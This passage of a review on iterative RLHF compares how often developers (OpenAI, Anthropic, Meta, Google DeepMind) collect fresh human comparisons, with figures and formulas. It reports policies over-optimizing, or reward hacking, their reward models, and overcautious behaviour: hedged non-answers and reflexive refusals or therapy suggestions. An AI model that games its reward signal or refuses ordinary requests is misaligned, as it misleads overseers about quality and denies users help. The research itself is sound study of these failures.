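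Training was also fairly short, at 256,000 episodes per policy, compared with one million in the 2020 project and two million in the 2019 project. The 256,000 episodes were split into 500 batches of 512 answers, and each customer prompt appeared about eight times. Episode counts are only a rough guide to how much training changed each policy, because the models and learning rates differed between projects.

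Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit in training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer. The policy may have reached the limit of what a model that size can learn from human preferences, or only the limit of what it could learn from this particular reward model. If the reward model was the limit, a new round of comparisons would have made further training worthwhile. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because the reward model stayed the same.

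Older comparisons may also have been more attractive because the three policy sizes shared one reward model. Comparisons made only for the newest 175-billion-parameter policy would have matched the two smaller policies less closely. Lowe says in the interview that labelers ranked answers from several different models.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised baseline of the same size 73 percent of the time, and to the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time. Comparisons of answers mostly from earlier models were therefore enough for a large improvement. A policy trained on newer comparisons might have done better still, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train one.

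Fresh labels could address some of the remaining faults. InstructGPT often gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that their instructions led labelers to reward caution and that the reward model learned to do the same. They also found that the model tended to accept false premises, probably because few training prompts contained any. For both faults they recommend adversarial data collection, in which people look for the current model's failures, label them, and add them to the training data.

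Comparisons can also become outdated when researchers change what they want from the model. InstructGPT's labeling instructions changed during the project. Contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the accumulated comparisons still reflected the earlier priorities, even if the compared answers closely resembled those of the current policy.

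### What OpenAI has said since

The InstructGPT paper doesn't give the number of labeling rounds, the share of comparisons that included a reinforcement-learned policy, or the turnaround time. The only hint about labeling speed is a screenshot of the labeling interface, where a timer reads 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third of 11 pages. The screenshot shows placeholder text instead of a real task, so the timer is weak evidence of how long labelers usually took.

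Compute alone probably did not rule out more rounds. Training the largest InstructGPT policy took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Still, the team tried only two learning rates at that size, citing limited compute.

OpenAI's researchers later explained the reasoning but not the schedule. On TalkRL, John Schulman gave the usual reason for repeating the cycle, which is that the reward model may no longer be accurate on the new policy's answers. He considers this worse than ordinary distribution shift because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. He was describing the general method, and said he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT. The Arize interview doesn't cover the timing of labels either.

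OpenAI gave slightly more detail about ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2022) describes the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to data collection. Trainers talked with the chatbot, then OpenAI picked one of its messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models and policies, and it "performed several iterations of this process". The announcement doesn't give the number or spacing of these iterations, and it doesn't establish how many InstructGPT had. Anthropic, by contrast, reported roughly weekly rounds for its own assistant that year.

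Repeated rounds did not remove every sign of over-optimization. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed both over-optimization and trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. More frequent labeling might have corrected the over-optimization, but not the trainers' preference for longer answers.

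## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and its weekly rounds

Anthropic collected comparisons in weekly rounds because its reward models were least reliable on very good answers, which a policy produces more often as it trains. The company was building a chat assistant from a 52-billion-parameter language model. Labelers asked it for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

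### Where the reward model became unreliable

Bai and colleagues first checked calibration, which is how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match people's choices. The predictions of reward models trained only on helpfulness matched very closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

But accuracy fell when both replies had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons of good replies can fix only the shortage of data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces that shortage to the starting model, whose outputs mostly get low rewards.

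To see how this affected reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues split the roughly 140,000 comparisons collected before the weekly rounds in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check its scores. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to exploit errors that came from that model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

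This test needed no new labels, whereas asking people to compare snapshots of the policy would have been slow and expensive. But the test probably understates the problem, because both reward models learned from the same group of labelers judging the same kinds of replies. The models may therefore share some errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error gets high scores from both.

The KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. Anthropic set the penalty's strength, β, at 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT. A policy that had moved 100 nats away, farther than Anthropic's policies were for most of their training, lost only 0.1 points of reward. That is equivalent to the difference between a 50 percent and a 52.5 percent chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Because it was so weak, the results depended heavily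 on the reward model staying accurate as the policy changed.

### The weekly loop

Each round had four steps:

1. Anthropic put its best current policies into the chat interface.
2. Labelers talked with them and chose between their replies.
3. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models on the whole set.
4. They trained new policies against those reward models, starting again from the original assistant, and used the best of them in the next round.

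Anthropic had trained the original assistant, a language model, to respond as if it had just read several example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy each time are the two choices that worked best in the later simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

The rounds were roughly a week apart and went on for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues did not compare the weekly interval with others. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter intervals bring larger gains, but that training new models from scratch each time then takes a lot of computation.

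Anthropic deployed several snapshots of the policy to labelers at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, and a choice between two nearly identical replies gives the reward model little information. Using several snapshots kept the replies more varied and let the researchers compare the snapshots with each other. In return, the researchers accepted some staleness, since some of the new labels were for replies from older policies.

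### How many comparisons the rounds produced

Before the weekly rounds, Anthropic collected comparisons from two simpler sources, the original assistant and the same assistant with best-of-N sampling, usually with 16 candidate replies.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant ("base") | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
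| Policies from the weekly rounds ("online") | 22,000 | none |

The weekly rounds supplied 22,000 comparisons over five weeks, about 19 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 14 percent of all comparisons. That is about 4,400 a week, or 1,100 conversations at four comparisons each. Early in a two-day GPT-2 run, training would have used 4,400 labels in less than two hours.

Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 regular labelers. If they did all the online work, each averaged about 150 comparisons a week, or 37 conversations. About half of the group came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid by the task, and they produced 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a typical week. The rest came from Upwork and earned an hourly wage.

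The extra comparisons alone should have made little difference. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on the earlier helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Going from 96,000 helpfulness comparisons to 118,000 raises the predicted accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so any large benefit from the weekly labels must have come from the kind of replies people compared.

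Labelers' time also limited the supply of prompts. For reinforcement learning, Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from the earlier conversations and had a large language model write another 369,000, using about ten good human-written prompts as examples. Policies learned about equally fast from either kind, so the researchers combined them.

### The controlled experiment

Labelers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to policies trained only on the earlier data. But the newer policies had other advantages. Their training used about 20 percent more comparisons, PPO made four passes over each sample instead of one, and the reward model could process conversations twice as long.

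Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with two new policies, both trained only for helpfulness and with the same settings. One learned from a reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other from a reward model trained on the same total number, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Labelers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

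The result is good evidence against collecting every comparison from the starting model. It doesn't show that the rounds had to be weekly, because only a third of the mixture came from them. Another third came from best-of-N sampling, which had already given labelers better replies to compare without any reinforcement learning. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the weekly rounds by testing the mixture against an equal number of comparisons from only the two earlier sources.

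The two runs also differed in their prompts. Each policy trained on the prompts from its own set of comparisons, plus some that a model had written, so the second policy trained on conversations that people had held with better assistants. During the weekly rounds, the Upwork labelers could also edit a reply, and Anthropic stored the edited version as better than the original. These edits added human writing that the base data lacked, but Bai and colleagues estimate that less than 10 percent of the online data was affected.

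The labelers changed over the project. Bai and colleagues think the labelers' quality probably improved, which would make the later comparisons better regardless of which policy wrote the replies. Experienced labelers may also have chosen more unusual topics, because Anthropic discouraged repetition.

### What the reward models could still not predict

The final reward model, trained on all three sources, agreed with labelers on 74 percent of held-out base comparisons, 70 percent of those from best-of-N sampling and 67 percent of those from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better replies, which are harder to rank. They saw the decline as a reason for optimism about the weekly rounds, since a reward model can learn more from hard comparisons than from easy ones. But labelers also disagree most on hard comparisons, so some of the reward model's errors may come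 from noise in the labels that no model could predict.

The same reward model scored the online replies highest of the three sources. This fits the aim of collecting more data on very good answers, but the scores are not independent evidence of quality, because the reward model had helped to define "very good".

When labelers compared snapshots from the training run, their choices showed that the policies had improved, but much less than the reward model's rising scores implied. Bai and colleagues suggest three causes.

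The largest cause of the gap that the researchers could measure was a change in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that earlier models had taken part in. In the human tests, the models being compared had also written all the assistant's earlier replies. When the researchers had the reward model score the labelers' actual conversations, much of the gap disappeared. Fresh conversations should help with this problem too, because they supply newer prompts for the next policy, but the experiment did not separate the value of new prompts from that of new labels.

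Another possible cause is that preferences do not add up the way scores do. Suppose reply A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over B 88 percent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 98 percent of the time. The first two predictions can be right while the third is too high, and the error grows as a policy moves further from its starting point.

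The third cause is over-optimization. After five weeks of fresh labels, the reward model still overrated the policy on the labelers' actual conversations, even though it had been trained on all the weekly data.

### Red-teaming, where more labels would not have helped

Anthropic collected no red-teaming comparisons in the weekly rounds, although its earlier policies had over-optimized harmlessness. Many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

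Red-teaming labelers picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there, so the data showed in detail what the assistant should avoid but very little of what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like. The assistant could easily learn to refuse flatly, but it had few examples of anything better. Bai and colleagues wanted it to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the problem, because new comparisons can correct a policy only if the question labelers answer matches what the developer wants. The team partly solved it by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have labelers pick the best reply to harmful requests in future.

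### Why the rounds were easier to run

Because Anthropic changed the reward model and the policies in the chat interface only between weekly rounds, it avoided most of the problems that had led OpenAI in 2019 to stop collecting labels during training.

Anthropic used little of the extra time to check labels. It selected labelers by how well they wrote, on the theory that someone who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. The researchers began with US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification. They identified the roughly 20 who had produced about 80 percent of the data, read samples of their conversations, and kept those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They vetted Upwork labelers similarly. Afterward they stayed in daily contact with the regular group, mainly to announce tasks, discuss hard cases and hear about bugs.

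This kind of vetting did not depend on which policy the labelers were talking to. Benchmark questions would have depended on the policy, and Bai and colleagues found them hard to use in open-ended conversations with models that they kept updating. Weekly rounds did not keep benchmarks from going out of date, so Anthropic did not use any. Bai and colleagues also had labelers review each other's conversations, but people who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their choices were harder. Rating labelers by their work as reviewers did not help either, since those ratings matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly.

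The result was low agreement between researchers and labelers, who chose the same reply about 63 percent of the time. Corrected for chance on the scale used above for the summarization projects, their agreement was 0.26, less than half of the 0.54 that OpenAI reached in 2020 and no better than the higher of the two estimates for its 2019 labelers. The sample had only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unusually hard, because their reward models also did worse on it than on the full test set.

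The researchers accepted this level of agreement because they expected a large, varied dataset to be about as valuable as a smaller one that they had checked carefully. In support of this, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, which suggests that many of the labelers' errors were random and averaged out in training. Training did not remove errors that labelers shared, such as their frequent preference for replies with broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. A week was long enough to check a link, but the researchers did not expect labelers to do much fact-checking.

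### Labelers who waited for the model

Labelers in Anthropic's project sometimes had to wait for the models. They could read an ordinary reply as the model wrote it, but with best-of-N sampling they saw nothing until the model had finished all its candidate replies and the reward model had chosen one. When the researchers compared a slow model with a fast one, they held back the fast reply until both were ready, so that speed would not influence the labelers' choice.

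The delay mattered most to the Mechanical Turk labelers, who earned less per hour when each task took longer. They told Anthropic, which raised their pay.

Reinforcement learning removed much of this wait by moving computation from each turn of the conversation to the time between rounds. A trained policy needs to write only one candidate for each reply shown, and Bai and colleagues estimate very roughly that their final policies did at least as well as the original assistant choosing the best of 64 candidates.

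### Llama 2 and its 14 weekly batches

Meta used a similar schedule for the chat version of Llama 2 and collected far more labels. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered comparisons of replies from the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of tuning, to keep its reward models accurate. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was.

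Meta received 14 weekly batches, which grew quickly as it hired more labelers and the existing ones became faster:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 799 |

Meta's first batch was slightly larger than an average week's collection at Anthropic, and its last was 57 times that average. More than half of the comparisons arrived in the final four weeks. Conversations also got longer, partly because Meta asked for more turns. Each comparison therefore took more reading, but hiring still raised throughput.

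*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both Anthropic and Meta as repeating the whole process weekly. Meta clearly collected labels weekly, but it is less clear that it updated its policy that often. It numbered only five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one for every three batches, though it may have deployed unnumbered variants in between.

Up to the fourth version, Meta used best-of-N sampling with its largest model and trained the policy to imitate the winning answers. It added PPO only as a final stage, which ran for 200 to 400 iterations. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the 70-billion-parameter model, that stage took 18 to 37 hours, which fits easily between two weekly batches.

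Meta found that training only on the newest data could make a model worse. It trained the third version solely on answers from the second, and the third wrote worse rhyming poems than earlier versions had. Adding the best answers from all previous versions fixed this. These answers were examples for the policy to imitate. Meta also kept old human comparisons, training its reward models on its own labels and on comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's, and it saw no harm from the older data.

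In each new round, Meta also had labelers compare replies from the new policy with replies from the previous one. It could then use the same labels to train the next reward model and to check whether the policy had become worse. Meta also scored policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. These scores did not diverge from those of its own reward model, and Meta suspected that the repeated updates were the reason, but it did not train a policy without them for comparison.

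As the policies improved, the comparisons became harder, and labelers marked a dramatically larger share as "negligibly better" or "unsure" over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched labelers' choices on 81 percent of pairs with a significantly better reply, but on only 55 percent of these near-ties, barely above chance. Later batches therefore contained more comparisons that were of very little use for training the reward model. Total accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended, so the added data made up for at least some of this loss.

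### Longer rounds at Meta since then

Meta kept collecting labels in rounds after Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons, and the prompts got harder as the models improved. Meta trained its reward models on all the available comparisons, but it used only the latest batches for DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. An old comparison can still help train a reward model to predict what people like, but DPO uses it to adjust the probabilities of answers that the current policy may no longer write.

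*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer series of updates to the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Trained labelers supplied the main reward signal by comparing replies, partly in conversations sampled from real users. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta also tested each new version on users for seven days. The aim was to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters, so these results don't show whether the replies became more helpful.

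Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement on both measures. The exception was version 12, which came after 11 rounds of new data. On prompts from users, Meta's reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of cases, well above the usual win rate of 50 to 65 percent. On prompts from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7 percent. After release, users came back about as regularly as before but used it 2.9 percent less. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had over-optimized the reward model within that round. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aim for a win rate of about 60 percent, with 65 percent as the upper limit.

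## What later experiments found about fresh and old comparisons

The OpenAI and Anthropic projects did not establish how much a developer gains, for a fixed number of labels, by collecting them on the current policy's outputs instead of the starting model's. Anthropic's controlled experiment came closest, but its better dataset mixed three sources of replies. Later researchers could control the number of labels more easily because they replaced the labelers with a language model. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that open-source projects usually can't afford human feedback. A simulated labeler answers at once and never gets tired, so these experiments estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons but not the drawbacks of waiting for them.

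### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked why policies learn more from their own new answers than from stored ones. An 11-billion-parameter model acted as the labeler, judging existing pairs of answers for four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. In the offline runs, the policy learned directly from those pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers that the policy wrote as it trained. Both kinds of run used the same loss, a relative of DPO's, and neither received new labels from the large model.

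At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online runs cover more varied answers | Train offline on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on chat |
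| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| The loss function handles stored pairs badly | Imitate the winner of each pair instead | Gap remained, except on chat |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

The first test is the most informative about timing. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy gets the same data at the same moments. Random order worked much less well, but a little shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped sharply only when the order became very mixed. A policy can apparently learn from answers that are slightly out of date.

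In the second test, a new policy learned very little from comparisons between the finished online policy's answers, even though those answers were far better than the starting model's. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. The tests therefore support the idea that comparisons help most when they involve answers the policy in training is likely to write. Answers in public datasets often don't meet this condition. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) checked 2,000 prompts from one such dataset and found that every starting policy it tested gave its own answers a higher probability than the stored ones.

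Fresh answers can't fully replace fresh labels, because the preference model in the online runs became less accurate as the policy's answers grew less like those in the stored pairs. Tang and colleagues did not test how much new labels would have helped.

### What new labels added at a fixed budget

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* includes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this. Its researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with 77,000 labels from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which also scored the results:

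| Method | New answers during training | New labels during training | Score | Score on unfamiliar prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | no | no | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| Repeated sampling, judged by a model of the stored labels | yes | no | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Repeated rounds of labeling | yes | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The last method began with 25,000 stored comparisons and used the other 52,000 labels on new comparisons during training. Each new comparison paired an answer from the current policy with one from the starting model.

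Training with fresh labels gave the best score, 0.52 points above DPO on stored pairs, but 0.44 points of that gain came from repeatedly sampling new answers and judging them with a model trained on the old labels. The remaining 0.08 points may partly reflect length, since the fresh-label policy's answers were about 10 percent longer and reward models often give longer answers higher scores. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar prompts, the fresh-label policy did better on the familiar ones, but there was almost no difference on the unfamiliar ones.

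This is the best evidence that a developer can make substantial progress with old labels. It may understate the value of fresh human labels, because a reward model is probably easier to imitate than a group of people who disagree. Because of distribution shift, the researchers prefer fresh human feedback to judgments from a model trained on old labels.

They also developed a theory of learning in batches. Its main assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. In each round, one policy maximizes the current estimate of the reward, while a second explores answers whose value relative to the first policy's is most uncertain. To bring the policy within ε of the best possible reward, each round needs roughly this many labels:

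labels per round = d/(γ²ε²), where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B))

B is a limit on the size of the rewards. The number of rounds depends only on d, the number of features, so halving the error takes four times as many labels per round but no additional rounds. This favors large batches. The theory requires about 36 rounds for ten features and about 9,000 for a thousand, but a language model has no known list of features, so a developer cannot use the theory to decide how many rounds to plan.

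Under the formula, more lopsided preferences also require more labels. Raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies the number needed by almost 900, because when one answer wins nearly every time, another comparison reveals little about how much better it is. According to *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, all earlier algorithms for online RLHF had this exponential dependence on the range of rewards. The paper proposes an algorithm that makes the dependence polynomial.

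### Updating the models after every 64 labels

The largest estimate of what fresh labels can save comes from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 labels, with one label per prompt:

| Method | Answers that receive labels | When the models change | Rounds for 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model's | after all the labels | 1 |
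| Periodic | the latest policy's | every 25,600 labels | about 8 |
| Online | the current policy's, in random pairs | every 64 labels | 3,125 |
| Information-directed | the current policy's, in the most uncertain pairs | every 64 labels | 3,125 |

The periodic method trains a new reward model and a new policy from their starting points in every round, much as Anthropic did. The two online methods keep the same models and adjust them a little at a time:

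1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The system chooses two of the 16 answers to each prompt and requests a label.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model, on these 64 prompts and on another 64 that need no labels.
5. The updated policy writes the next set of answers.

The reward model here changes more than 300 times in the first 20,000 labels, while the 2019 GPT-2 system rebuilt its reward model only 20 times in a run.

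Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce an answer:

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

Here p is the reward model's probability that the answer beats its partner, and ε is a small positive constant that the researchers call an "affirmative nudge". Suppose p is 0.7 for the better answer and ε is 0.05. Without the nudge, the better answer gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With it, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better answer more than it lowers the worse one. In Tang and colleagues' own runs, even the winning answers in the stored pairs became less probable as training went on, and the nudge may counteract this.

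### Choosing pairs that the reward model is unsure about

The information-directed method adds a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Alongside the usual score, 100 small networks make separate predictions from the same internal representation of the answer. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels, so their predictions can differ on answers where the labels collected so far don't determine the result. Together, the networks add well under 5 percent to the size of the reward model.

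Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the system calculates how much the 100 predictions vary, and it sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeler. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50 percent chance of winning, the variance is zero. The two answers are probably about equally good, and a label would add little information. If half the networks predict 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right. Variance can therefore distinguish evenly matched answers from a lack of knowledge, which the entropy measure that the GPT-2 team had considered can't do.

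In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral", which disagree, and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With this method, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. To imitate human inconsistency, it picked winners at random according to its predicted probabilities, so an answer with a 70 percent chance of winning lost three times in ten. The same model also evaluated the finished policies, so a method that learned the model's peculiarities faster would score higher, whether or not people shared them.

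### How much of the saving came from the schedule

Asghari and colleagues don't say how much of the tenfold saving comes from frequent updates and how much from the choice of pairs. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, plain online and periodic training both helped but performed worse than the full method. So the update schedule alone does not explain the tenfold saving.

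Even offline and plain online training differ in more than timing. The online version includes the nudge and trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline version, as the researchers describe it, has no nudge and trains on random pairs. The researchers also tuned each method separately by trial and error, which gives every method a fair chance but makes it harder to attribute the gain to one feature.

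The comparison with batches is even weaker, because at 20,000 labels the periodic method has not finished its first round of 25,600 and has learned only from the starting model's answers. The main result so far shows that frequent updates and well-chosen pairs beat a single batch of that size, but it does not show how four or five rounds of 4,000 labels would have done.

Choosing pairs well can help even when the schedule stays the same. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already used uncertainty to select queries and reached high performance with far fewer of them, while the language model stayed fixed. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on query selection reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of two to five. If query selection helped as much in their own experiment, which is far from certain, fresh answers and the other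 changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five.

The experiment did not model labeling time. Collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can begin. With the simulator, these rounds took almost no time. With human labelers, the method would need far fewer labels, but training would have to pause in every round until they responded.

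### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels under their method would match a billion under offline training. No run used more than 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested. They fitted this formula to the win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Each method has its own a and b. A larger b means the policy's remaining losses shrink faster as labels accumulate, and the projected saving depends heavily on the ratio of the two b values. The headline figures imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 71-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

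The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100 percent. A few more runs at larger sizes could easily change the estimate, whereas the researchers actually observed the tenfold saving.

### Asking an expert again when training goes wrong

For some tasks, only a few people can give useful judgments, and each judgment takes a long time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much models could improve from a small amount of detailed criticism. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Larger Claude Opus models stood in for the human expert, critiquing each answer and scoring it from 0 to 100.

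A copy of the smaller model served as the reward model. In one group of experiments, Ye and Benton improved it only by changing its instructions:

1. The expert critiques fresh answers from the current policy.
2. A strong language model turns some of the critiques into a grading rubric for the reward model.
3. The policy trains against the reward model for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new answers. If the average has dropped by more than a standard deviation, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues.

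The researchers checked this often because they found over-optimization hard to reverse. In a second group of experiments, they fine-tuned the reward model on the critiques and collected new ones at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

They measured success against a policy that trained directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 of them. Direct training raised the story score by 39 points and the research score by 18. The table shows how much of that improvement each method recovered, and how many fewer expert judgments it used:

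| Reward model | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert training | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, updated during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smallest datasets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest datasets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The 50-fold saving therefore comes with only about a third of the possible improvement. On Haiku 4.5, updating the rubrics was no better than giving the reward model the expert's original instructions and making no further changes. Fine-tuning worked well on both models. With only one or two runs per method, small differences between the percentages mean little.

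These savings are not comparable with Google DeepMind's tenfold figure. Asghari and colleagues compared fresh labels with a single batch of old ones, whereas Ye and Benton compared occasional critiques with having an expert score every answer in training, which most developers have never been able to do.

One of their additional tests does bear directly on old and new labels. They froze the fine-tuned reward model from each round and trained a new Qwen3-8B policy against it from the beginning. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the starting model's, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed with the expert more closely. Policies trained against the second- or third-round models recovered the whole improvement, while the one trained against the first-round model did not. The later models had also learned from more critiques in total,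 so freshness may explain only part of their advantage.

In the story experiment, two or three rounds of critiques were enough for a full training run with no further help from the expert. This result is more encouraging about frozen reward models than the 2018 Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, in which new agents exploited frozen reward models in several games.

The content of the feedback mattered too. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in their largest fine-tuning runs, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. Collecting new scores restored the reward model's accuracy each time, but only briefly. With critiques, the reward model captured the expert's preferences better, so it stayed useful for longer between requests for feedback.

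### When old comparisons are nearly enough

General chat was the exception in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The chat data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. When the policy imitated the winning answer in each stored pair, offline training did about as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL divergences. Perhaps the stored winners were already good enough to copy. With the same imitation loss, training on shuffled data from an online run also matched online training on the other tasks. A developer can't have such data in advance, because it contains answers from every stage of training, but collecting comparisons in rounds gradually produces something similar. This supports the common practice of keeping old comparisons when new ones arrive.

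The evidence on choosing informative examples is mixed. Ye and Benton tried selecting answers on which the reward model's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, and found neither method better than random choice. But they selected only the five or ten examples that fit into a prompt, and two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the much larger gains that Asghari and colleagues found when they selected thousands of pairs.

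Fresh comparisons can also be useless if both answers are equally poor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a type of algorithm that favors answers of uncertain value. Its example has three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. If the good answer does not come up early, the policy keeps generating the two bad ones because their value relative to the good one is still uncertain. Each label then compares the bad answers with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

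Li and Yan show that the policy has at least a 16 percent chance of staying far from the best one for e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds of fresh labels. Comparing every new answer with one from the starting model can also fail, because the new answer nearly always wins if the starting model is bad enough. They instead compare the current policy's answers with the previous policy's, as Meta had done in some of its comparisons for Llama 2.

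## How much time human labels add to training

The cost of waiting for human labels depends on how often training has to stop for them and how long each stop lasts. With batched collection, a project takes roughly:

total time = rounds × (labeling + quality checks + reward model training + policy training)

The labeling time in each round has two parts:

labeling = labels per round ÷ throughput + floor

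The floor is the time that remains however many labelers a developer hires. It includes reading a comparison, waiting in a queue, and the nights and weekends when nobody is working. Combining the two lines gives:

total time = all labels ÷ throughput + rounds × (floor + quality checks + reward model training + policy training)

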